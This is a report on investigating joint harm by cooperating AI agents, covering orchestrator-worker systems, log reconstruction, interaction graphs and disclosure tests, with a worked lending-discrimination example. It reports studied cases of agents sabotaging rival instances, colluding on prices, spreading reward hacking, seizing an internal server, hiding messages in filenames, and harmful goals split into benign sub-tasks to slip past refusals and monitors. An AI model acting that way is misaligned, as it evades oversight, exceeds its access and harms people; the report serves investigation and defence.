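# Attributing intent and responsibility when cooperating AI agents cause harm together

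## How groups of AI agents work and how harm can arise between them

In the study of AI systems, attribution means working out which agents, people and organisations brought about an outcome, whether any of them intended it, and who must answer for it. With a single agent, this mostly means reading one log. It gets harder when many agents share a task, because steps that each look ordinary can together cause harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found that by mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another. Coding tools were an exception, since they already start helper agents to work on sub-tasks in parallel. Agents that nobody meant to connect can also interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

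An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (for example, by searching the web or editing a file), the result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop starts again. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, which is the text it works from (its instructions, earlier steps and tool results). Many instances of one model can run at the same time. The transcript, or trajectory, is the stored record of one instance's inputs, reasoning, messages and tool calls. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

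### One run, from request to merged result

Groups of agents often have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called workers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. A user asks agent A, the orchestrator, for the report. A tells agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and net income figures from the filings. Agent D runs code to look for trends in those figures and the market news. A then merges the results into a summary for the user, who may never learn that four agents were involved.

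This run leaves four transcripts that overlap less than one might expect. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each worker in the company's coding tool, Claude Code, runs in its own context window and returns only a summary. Suppose the report's agents work the same way and D reads the wrong column of a table. The mistake would appear in D's transcript, while A's would contain just a confident sentence about a trend. Or suppose the user warned A that one company had since corrected its filing, and A left the warning out of its instructions. B, C and D would all have done their jobs properly, and only A's transcript would show what went wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) observes that workers generally have no view of the full task, so when the lead agent divides it poorly, all their work suffers.

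Anthropic's Research system follows the orchestrator-worker pattern, with a lead agent and specialised workers running in parallel. Agent teams in Anthropic's Claude Code are looser, as their members also message each other directly. An investigator who reads only the lead agent's transcript will miss part of the team's conversation.

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, through a shared environment of files, repositories, caches or sites that several of them can read or change. Reid and colleagues' 2026 study describes a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof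 that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

### How instances differ from human colleagues

It is tempting to think of a group of agents as an office. The comparison fails in a few ways that matter for attribution.

Instances of one model tend to act alike because they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and no other means of coordinating. They adopted the same bad strategy of repeating their requests, and one run produced 2.4 million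 job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Different models also tend to act alike, though less closely. Reid and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Matching behaviour across transcripts is weak evidence of a plan, because instances of the same model can make the same unusual choice without any contact. If 18 human employees all picked the same odd name for something, an investigator would suspect that they had talked, but 18 instances could each arrive at that name separately.

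Agents that share weights can still have conflicting goals. Anthropic set three instances of one model to work on the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling it about the others. Instances of every model tested took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their rivals. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that killed competing processes on a loop, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Newer models were better at ending the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. The instances had the same dispositions throughout, and came into conflict because of one line in their instructions.

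Instances do not share a memory. Unlike a person, who carries what they learn in one meeting into the next, an instance starts with only what its context contains. It can learn what another instance has learned only if the system provides a channel, such as a message, a file or a memory store. An investigator has to find that channel to establish what one agent could have known about another.

### Four patterns of joint harm

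Joint harm is a harmful outcome that no single transcript explains. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known classification of multi-agent failures, which sorts them by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to work together. They are in conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, as in the fight over the programming languages. They collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance on prices. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group can have dangerous goals and capabilities that "cannot be ascribed to any individual" agent.

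That scheme suits a designer, who knows what the agents were told to do. An investigator often starts from the damage and has to discover the objectives, so asking how the harm came about is more useful. There are four main patterns.

A person or an orchestrator can hide a harmful goal by splitting the work into sub-tasks that look benign. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. The group had Claude break the campaign into such sub-tasks and then had other Claude instances carry them out. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that Anthropic's monitoring failed against this division of the work. The people behind the campaign had a harmful goal, but it was hard to detect in any one instance's part.

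Agents can also knowingly pursue a shared goal. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each was to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, leaving a written record of the agreement. With every direct channel removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny, using the public listings. This second result is much harder to interpret, because similar instances given similar figures might settle on one price without a joint aim. Outside the laboratory, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 used filenames as a hidden message board.

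In a third pattern, a behaviour spreads from agent to agent. The most direct evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave coding agents problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code that passed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

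The records of these experiments may not be enough for an investigator to tell why agents cheated. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Cheating that seems to spread from agent to agent may therefore be many instances reacting the same way to the same instruction, and only an experiment that changes one thing at a time can distinguish the two.

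The habit also depended mostly on the context. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure fell to 39%. Not every model followed this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had an accepted cheat in view.

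Finally, actions that are harmless on their own can cause harm together without anyone intending it. In an invented example from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles and passes the forecast to two other agents. The inventory agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Each agent does its job, but customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. In their 2026 study, Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that such an outcome can only be attributed to the participating agents together. That seems right for the agents, but it leaves open whether someone designing the system should have noticed that the inventory and pricing agents never checked with each other.

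Real incidents can mix these patterns. An agent may pick up a bad habit from its peers and then work with them on purpose.

### Cause, intent and answerability

Any joint harm raises three questions: what caused it, who or what intended it, and who must answer for it. Everyday talk of "responsibility" conflates them, but in a group of agents the answers often differ. The hackers behind GTG-1002 clearly intended the espionage. The Claude instances that carried out its sub-tasks helped cause it, but that does not mean that any of them intended it, even in the minimal, functional sense that bringing about the outcome helps explain why an agent chose its action. In the retail example, the agents caused the loss and nothing in the system intended it, yet the retailer would still want to know which of its staff had approved the set-up.

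Reid and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate causal attribution (which agent produced the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the agent's action). Either can fail while the other succeeds. An investigator might be certain which agent was at fault but unable to tell who authorised its action, because it used a service account shared by several principals. In large groups, it also becomes hard to track who is accountable for what, a difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues call by an older name, the "problem of many hands". Intent has to be investigated separately, because even a complete causal chain and a named owner don't establish the purpose of an action.

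### A lending example

In an invented case, a bank asks an orchestrator, P, to build a credit score that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. P asks worker A for the applicants' postcodes and worker B for their shopping records, and combines whatever they send with the bank's repayment data. In this city, people of different ethnic groups tend to live in different districts and use different shops. Either data set is therefore enough to make the score stand in for ethnicity, and the bank refuses loans to members of one group who would have repaid them.

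The harm occurs if P combines the data and at least one of A and B delivers:

harm = P and (A or B)

Each of the three agents either does its part or does not, which makes eight possible cases. Harm results in the three cases where P and at least one of the two workers, A and B, do their parts. Suppose both workers sent their data. P would still have produced the harmful score from B's shopping records if A had sent nothing, and from A's postcodes if B had sent nothing. The score would not have existed if P had not combined the data.

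All three transcripts look like ordinary data work, and none contains the word "ethnicity". In them, A receives a request for postcodes, queries a database and sends back a table. B does the same for purchases. P joins some tables, fits a statistical model and checks how well it predicts repayment.

As it stands, the case is one of harmless contributions that combine badly. But suppose that a manager at the bank wanted to keep one ethnic group out, knew what the postcodes and purchases would reveal, and told P to collect them "to improve accuracy". The case would then be one of a harmful goal hidden by splitting it up. The causal formula would be the same, and the workers' transcripts may well be identical.

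## Building one record from many transcripts

In the lending example, an investigator has to link the three transcripts to one another and to the tables the agents passed between them to see how the score became a proxy for ethnicity. This is quick with three agents, but it can take up most of an investigation when there are hundreds. Any gap in the combined record can distort every later finding about cause, intent or blame.

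### From saved logs to a single timeline

An investigator should save the logs before anyone restarts or repairs the system, because a restart can wipe temporary files. In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory, an internal server they were only supposed to use to download software packages. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage.

Investigators need other records saved along with the transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. In one of its examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. The agent's decision would look puzzling in the transcript, and the investigator would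 have to look at the surrounding software to understand it.

Every instance then needs a stable identity, which the most obvious labels do not provide. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a hash of the model, a short code that is always the same for identical data, can group agents of one release but cannot tell its instances apart. An IP address may not reliably identify an instance either, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Names that agents choose for themselves are also unreliable. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, sorting the work by branch name would have merged 18 agents into one.

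*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each run of a short-lived agent its own identifier, giving a copied agent a new one, and having each worker carry a verifiable link to the agent that started it. With that link, an investigator can trace a worker to its orchestrator and then to whoever set the task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) would extend the chain to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

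The next items to add to the record are the messages, tool calls and changes to shared files. A relay program between the agents and the model can capture what the agents receive and produce, because every request and response passes through it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded three agent systems this way without changing the agents' own code. But a relay misses anything that happens without a call to the model. An agent may start a script that keeps writing files for hours after the agent's last step, so the storage system needs its own log of who changed which file and when.

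The timestamps in these logs will often conflict. Solozobov (2026) observes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that timestamps are local to each agent and that nothing coordinates the order of events between agents. Investigators can use messages to estimate how far apart two agents' clocks are, because no agent can receive a message before another has sent it. If P's log shows a request to A leaving at 10:00:05 and A's log shows it arriving at 10:00:02, A's clock must be at least 3 seconds behind P's. If A's reply leaves at 10:00:20 by A's clock and arrives at 10:00:30 by P's, A's clock is at most 10 seconds behind. More messages in both directions narrow the range.

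Some transcripts give no times for individual steps. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates them from the points where an agent happened to see the current time, spacing the steps between two such points evenly. When tested against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

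### What a log entry needs

A log entry describes one step of one instance. Chen and colleagues' format includes the step number, the agent, everything the agent received and produced, and any exchange with a tool. Investigators of joint harm need a few more fields, most importantly the parent task and the objects the step read or wrote.

| Field | What it holds | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | An identifier for one running copy | Which agent took this step? |
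| Model version | The exact release, with its settings | Would other instances of this model have done the same? |
| Parent task | The task, and the person or agent that handed it over | Where did the request come from? |
| Full input | Everything in the context at this step | What could the agent have known? |
| Output | Reasoning, messages and tool calls | What did the agent do, and what reasons did it write down? |
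| Time | The clock reading, and whose clock it was | Could this step have influenced a later one? |
| Objects read and written | Files, records and pages, with a hash of each | Could agents have affected each other without a message? |
| Account | The credential behind the action | Who authorised it? |

The hashes are needed because files change. If P reads a file of postcodes at noon and A overwrites it at one o'clock, an investigator who had only the file's name might assume that P used the later data. With a hash recorded at each read and write, the investigator can tell which version P saw.

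### Drawing the interaction graph

With entries like these, an investigator can draw an interaction graph. Its points are people, agents' steps and shared objects, and its arrows are delegations, messages, reads and writes. If the workers in the lending example returned their tables as files, the graph would have these arrows:

- bank → P (delegation: build a credit score)
- P → A and P → B (delegation: fetch postcodes, fetch shopping records)
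- A → postcode table and B → shopping table (write)
- postcode table → P, shopping table → P and repayment data → P (read)
- P → credit score (write)
- credit score → bank (read)

The investigator starts from the score and follows the arrows backwards to both workers and then to the bank. If the investigator reads transcripts one at a time, the arrows that run through files are the easiest to miss. In the AI Village case, a graph would have led from the four agents' long search back to a single empty file.

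An arrow shows only that influence was possible. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates links that the software recorded, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent itself declared, such as a citation. Declared links are the weakest, because an agent can cite a document it never used. An agent's written reasoning has the same weakness, because it may not reflect how the model reached the decision. Wang and colleagues also point out that a log can record a worker's message but cannot record that the outcome would have been different without it. An investigator should therefore mark whether each arrow was recorded, inferred or declared, and should not draw one merely because one step followed another.

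If a complete graph has no path from an agent to the harm, nothing the agent did can have contributed to it. When the graph has gaps, a missing path is only weak evidence of this. Even a complete graph doesn't show omissions, because a check that nobody made leaves no arrow.

Some evidence suggests that this work helps. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 failed runs in several forms and asked it which step had gone wrong. It was right in 46.4% of runs with the raw log, 48.8% when the log grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, and 52.0% with a graph of what each agent had taken from earlier ones. It did best, at 55.2%, when it designed a graph to fit each run and checked the original log while moving through the graph.

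Going from the raw log to the best graph gained 11 more runs out of 125, a useful but modest improvement. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when the log grouped steps by agent, so most of its improvement came from a change that requires no graph. On a second set of runs, from a hand-built system, the graph method reached 29.3% with Opus 5, which only matched the best earlier results.

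### How much complete traces help

The runs in that test came from Who&When, a benchmark whose logs contain what agents produced but not the instructions and context they worked from. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably say what had gone wrong. They then built their own benchmark to measure how much the missing material matters.

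The researchers ran three agent systems on public test tasks, either researching questions on the web or fixing software bugs, and kept the 220 failed runs out of 380. Two systems were groups of agents, and the third, SWE-Agent, was a single agent whose planning and tool modules the researchers treated as separate parts. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible agent and the step at which failure became unavoidable. They worked alone at first, then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

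GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to find the same agent and step. It could look through the outputs of all steps and open the full input and output of any step. It was also given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Chen and colleagues then removed the inputs, the description of the system (its agents, prompts, tools and code), or both.

| What GPT-4o could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
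|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that complete traces improved accuracy at finding the step by up to 76% in relative terms, or 13 percentage points in absolute terms.

Inputs help distinguish an agent that made a mistake from one that worked correctly with bad information. In the financial report example, someone who saw only the outputs would think the worker that used the outdated filing had picked the wrong figures. Its input would show that it never received the user's warning. The description of the system also helps, because it is hard to say that an agent neglected its job without knowing what the job was.

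When the judge could also rerun the system from a suspect step with a changed input and watch the next three steps, it found the correct step in 33% of runs. With complete traces but no correct answer to compare against, it found the step in only 26%. Many investigators are in this second position because they know that something went wrong but not what the agents should have produced.

Even with the complete trace, GPT-4o was wrong about the step in seven runs out of ten. A newer model would probably do better, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages. The runs were also fairly short, averaging 20 to 30 model calls in the two multi-agent systems. Each run had exactly one labelled culprit, but a joint harm may not have just one.

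*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to fall as transcripts grow, because redundant material obscures the original error. Filtering the record before passing it to the judge raised step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six methods. It makes sense to store the full record but read a selection, and to go back to the full record whenever the selection leaves something unexplained.

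### Estimating how much is missing

Investigators seldom know how many transcripts they are missing. If the agents communicated through a channel that kept its own record, such as a message board or shared folder, investigators can draw messages from that record at random and search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The share of messages they trace is an estimate of how much of the channel's traffic the transcripts cover. METR used this method on the message board from the July 2026 incident and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

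Suppose an investigator samples 60 messages and traces 51 of them, or 85%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, and a Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate might be. If p is the share traced, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 60, this comes to 0.829 ± 0.090, or about 74% to 92%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails at the extremes. If the investigator had traced all 60 messages, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, as if no transcript could be missing, while the Wilson interval would run from 94% to 100%. A larger sample narrows the interval. If the investigator had traced 204 of 240 messages, the share would still be 85%, but the interval would be about 80% to 89%.

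The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the traced and untraced messages. Suppose that 20 of the 60 messages concerned the harmful project and 40 were routine, and that the investigator traced 12 of the 20 and 39 of the 40. The total traced is still 51, but coverage of the messages about the harmful project is only 60%, with an interval of roughly 39% to 78%.

An agent that tries something risky is more likely to crash and lose the end of its transcript. If nobody thought to look for an agent, its whole transcript may be missing, and it may have been doing something the investigators had not imagined. The channel's own record still contains the messages that can't be traced to a transcript, so investigators can compare their topics, times and signatures with the rest. If these messages cluster around one name or one hour, a particular transcript is probably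 missing.

Because the method samples messages, it misses agents that read the board without posting and gives more weight to agents that post often. It also misses channels that kept no record. A failed search does not always mean that a transcript is missing, because the searcher may have overlooked the right line.

### Signs of a misleading record

Choosing transcripts by keyword tends to confirm what investigators already believed when they picked the keywords. If they believe the agents were stealing passwords, a search for "password" will return agents that stole passwords and miss the ones that planned the theft in other words. One sign of this problem is that only a small share of messages can be traced. In METR's first set of transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for indicators of intrusion, METR could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a closer search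 by OpenAI found 6. Selecting transcripts by a rule that doesn't depend on investigators' beliefs is safer, such as taking every instance that touched the shared folder during the period.

If agents used a channel that nobody logged, the records may show an instance using a file name, password or result that appears in none of its recorded inputs. OpenAI had not meant Artifactory to carry messages, so anyone who collected only the official channels would have seen agents acting on requests with no apparent source. To rule out a coincidence between similar instances, the investigator should look for details too specific to guess, such as a long random string.

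When agents share a credential, the server's log records them as a single user, even if there were hundreds of them. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for Artifactory by design. An account may be shared if it is active on several machines at once or works faster than a single instance could. The investigator can often tell the agents apart by matching each server entry with a tool call in a transcript. Matching is worthwhile even when every agent has its own identifier, because identifiers can be stolen, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns.

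If the agents could have altered the logs, the investigator needs a copy from outside their reach.

### Storage and privacy

Complete records are bulky, partly because a model receives its whole context again at every step. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to its context. Saving every input in full would take 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens, of which only 60,000 are distinct. A system can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing in each log entry which pieces the context contained. Reading the record may cost more than storing it. METR estimates that its investigation, which covered about 1,300 transcripts, used about $400,000 in AI model credits.

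Privacy is a harder problem. A complete log of the lending example would contain a second copy of every applicant's postcode and purchases. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using public tasks and a browser with no personal profile, and they suggest replacing sensitive text with hashes when releasing such traces. A hash would let an investigator confirm that P read exactly the table that A wrote, without exposing any addresses. But it would not reveal that the postcodes divided applicants along ethnic lines, which explains the harm in this case. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain detailed information and make it available to investigators on request. This keeps the information out of public reports, but someone still has to store it securely.

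Keeping full entries only for steps that look risky, such as payments, saves money but works poorly for joint harm, because the steps look ordinary one at a time. Worker A's database query would be among the first entries dropped. A better compromise is to keep the small fields for every step, including identifiers, times, objects and hashes, and to delete the full text after a fixed period unless an incident occurs. This would preserve the graph, but if the bank took two years to notice whom it had been refusing, the investigator would know only which agents had exchanged data, not what they had said.

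All of this assumes that one organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't control every agent on its own once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. If worker B belonged to a data broker, the bank's record would contain the request it sent and the table it got back. What B did in between would be in the broker's logs, which the bank could see only if the broker agreed or a contract or law required it.

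## Finding out what each worker knew of the overall goal

Once the record is in order, an investigator can work out how much of the overall goal each worker knew. An instance's knowledge comes from the text in its context and from its model's training. In the lending example, worker A's model had probably learned that postcodes correlate with ethnicity in many cities. But A's context never mentioned a credit score, so A had little reason to consider that correlation.

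The investigator should look at the model if a worker knew the goal and carried on, or at whoever divided the task if the worker could not have known.

### Why honest systems keep workers uninformed

Most workers see little of the whole task, usually for practical reasons. A model can take in only so much text at once, and long runs are expensive because the agent rereads a growing context at every step. The 30-step agent in the storage example had to read 930,000 tokens. Three workers that took ten of those steps each would read only 3 × 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 330,000 in total. Anything one worker passes to another adds to this figure, because the second worker rereads it at every later step. Splitting the task therefore saves the most when workers pass on very little.

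Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, prove that splitting a task where a single link joins its two parts never raises this cost, if whoever splits it knows in advance how the task will unfold. They also used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to test whether splitting improves the work. On everyday assistant tasks, a single agent scored 53.6 and their splitting method scored 71.8. On command-line tasks, where the steps depend more closely on one another, a single agent solved 76.7% and three existing splitting methods solved between 67.5% and 71.5%. An investigator can use these results to judge whether a split made sense. Someone who split a tightly connected task may have had a reason other than efficiency, although many tools split tasks by default.

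Privacy is another reason for a bank to give each worker only the data it needs. Worker B can fetch shopping records without seeing anyone's repayment history. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), models that serve several users commit more privacy violations as the interactions go on.

The orchestrator also shortens instructions when it passes them on. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business tasks and found that constraints tended to disappear unless the managing agent had written them into the sub-task. Workers may not realise that anything is missing. According to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), workers in most deployed systems don't know that an orchestrator exists,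 and it can edit messages without leaving a sign. Longer chains make this worse, because agents can lose context or misread a permission at each handover (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, 2026).

### How the same gap can hide a harmful purpose

A narrow brief is therefore no evidence of bad faith, which makes it useful to someone acting in bad faith. In the lending example, A and B would receive the same requests whatever the bank's motive.

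*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early statement of the problem. It showed that testing models for misuse one at a time, as developers were doing, is not enough. In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Claude did only harmless work, and Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model could enable harm without ever producing a malicious output. The gain was much smaller with some other models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which succeeded in 25% of cases alone and 31% with Claude's help.

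A year later, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 50 hard biology questions about dangerous topics. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly but 48% of the sub-questions made from them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%. GPT-5's answers to the sub-questions were enough to get about 45% of the original questions right, though some of these would have been lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice.

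*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the most relevant figures for agents. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, financial crime and evidence tampering. The tasks require tools such as databases, messaging systems and cloud storage, and split into six sub-tasks on average. The researchers cleared the agent's memory after every sub-task, so the agent could find traces of earlier sub-tasks only in the files and records it had changed.

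Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each task whole. When they received the same tasks in parts, they refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks but 43% to 68% of the split ones. Most of the split tasks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake.

Three separate safety models looked at the sub-tasks one at a time and judged about 97% of them benign, so it would be harsh to call the agents careless. If the other 3% were spread evenly, about one task in six would contain a suspicious part (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%). That is close to the highest refusal rate for the split tasks, so the agents may have refused mainly when a part was not quite harmless on its own. Anderson concludes more generally that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. Brown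 and colleagues argue that catching this kind of misuse requires looking across a user's separate requests.

An investigator can look for concealment by comparing what the orchestrator received with what it passed on. If the orchestrator cut dates, formats and background along with the purpose, it was probably saving space. If it passed on pages of detail and left out only the purpose, the omission needs an explanation. But an honest orchestrator may have decided that the purpose was irrelevant to the worker's job, so the instructions from the person who set the task are usually better evidence.

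### Four questions about each worker

For every worker, the investigator should list what the orchestrator told it, what it could have inferred, what it could have asked and what it reported back.

Investigators should check what the orchestrator told a worker by reading the worker's own recorded input, including any files it opened, because the orchestrator's later description of its instructions may leave things out.

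Inference is harder to assess because of hindsight. An investigator who knows that the score shut out an ethnic group may see every request for postcodes as a clue. One safeguard is to give fresh instances of the same model the worker's context and ask each to list the likely purposes of the task. If only one in 50 mentions discrimination, the worker could hardly have been expected to think of it. Asking about purposes invites suspicion, so the result probably overstates what a worker would notice while doing its task.

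The investigator should repeat this at several points in the transcript, because workers learn more as they go. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found markedly more refusals over the course of harmful tasks than at the first step. Ordinary-looking actions still often concealed the harm. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of tasks involving harassment and abuse but only 1.4% of those involving online fraud and scams.

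What a worker could have asked depends on the system. A worker that can send back only a final summary cannot ask questions before it acts, so it can only refuse, or carry on and mention its doubts at the end. A worker may need to ask about permission as well as purpose. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its access to something on behalf of another agent that lacks that access, because it assumes the request is authorised. If A could read the customer database and P could not, A should have had a way to check that P was entitled to the data, even if A had no need to know what the data was for.

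The last item, what the worker reported back, matters because a worker may see a warning sign and not report it. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, had agents answer questions from a set of files that included a forged record. When Claude Opus 5 read the record itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When it delegated the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, Haiku's report included that warning in only 96 of 180 runs. Even when the report included the warning, Opus 5 accepted the false record in 21 of the 96 runs, compared with one of the 180 runs in which it read the record itself.

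In the lending example, the answers look like this for the version in which nobody meant to discriminate:

| Agent | Told | Could have inferred | Could have asked | Reported back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Fetch the applicants' postcodes | That the bank was studying its applicants by area, but not why | What the postcodes were for, and whether P was entitled to them | A table of postcodes, with no comment |
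| Worker B | Fetch the applicants' shopping records | That the bank was studying how applicants spend money, but not why | What the records were for, and whether P was entitled to them | A table of purchases, with no comment |
| Orchestrator P | Build a score that predicts repayment | That postcodes and purchases could stand in for ethnicity, and that the score would affect who gets a loan | Whether anyone would check the score for unequal treatment | A score and its accuracy, with no check across groups |

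Only P could have seen the problem. It knew what the score was for, it had both data sets, and its model had very likely learned that such data can be a proxy for ethnicity.

In the version where a manager wanted to keep one ethnic group out, only P's row would change. It would now include the manager's instruction to collect these two data sets. The investigator would have to look at the manager's own messages to find the purpose.

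### The disclosure test

The table records what a worker knew, but not whether it would have acted differently had it known more. A disclosure test can help answer that. The investigator reruns the worker from the handover, with the overall goal added to its instructions, and sees whether it refuses or objects.

The investigator should rerun the exact model release from the incident, with the same context and with copies of its tools that can't affect anything real. Models vary from run to run, so the investigator needs many runs in which the worker is told the goal and many in which it isn't. A third set, with harmless extra text in place of the goal, helps rule out the possibility that any change to the instructions would have had the same effect. If A sends the postcodes in all 40 unchanged runs and all 40 runs with harmless extra text, but in only 4 of the 40 where it learns that the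 manager wants to keep one ethnic group out, then A's ignorance of the goal almost certainly accounts for the difference.

The investigator also has to decide what to tell A. In the innocent version of the example, the true goal was to produce a credit score, not to discriminate, and A might reasonably help with that. The investigator could instead tell A that the score will turn away people who would have repaid, although nobody knew this at the time. If A then refused, it would show that an earlier check for unequal treatment could have prevented the harm, but not that anyone had deliberately withheld information from A.

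Each result has different implications for the worker, the orchestrator and the design of the handover:

| Result | The worker | The orchestrator | The handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on without the goal, refuses with it | Would probably have refused if it had known | Left out something important, if it knew the goal itself | Should include the purpose |
| Carries on in both cases | Ignorance does not explain what it did | Its omission made no difference to this worker | Needs a separate check, because more information would not have helped |
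| Objects to the goal but carries on | Sees the problem and leaves the decision to others | May or may not have acted on a warning | Needs a route by which an objection can stop the work |
| Often refuses even without the goal | Had enough information to refuse, so the original run was unusual | May have sent the task out again until a worker accepted it | Already contained enough information |

An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes close to a disclosure test. They gave the same brief to single agents and to teams of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1. In the brief, a fictional bank asked for a strategy to attract and keep its most profitable borrowers. It explained that these often included poorer households and certain minority communities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. In the published examples, a single agent refused and proposed a responsible lending plan instead.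 A team produced a plan that targeted postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and included paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

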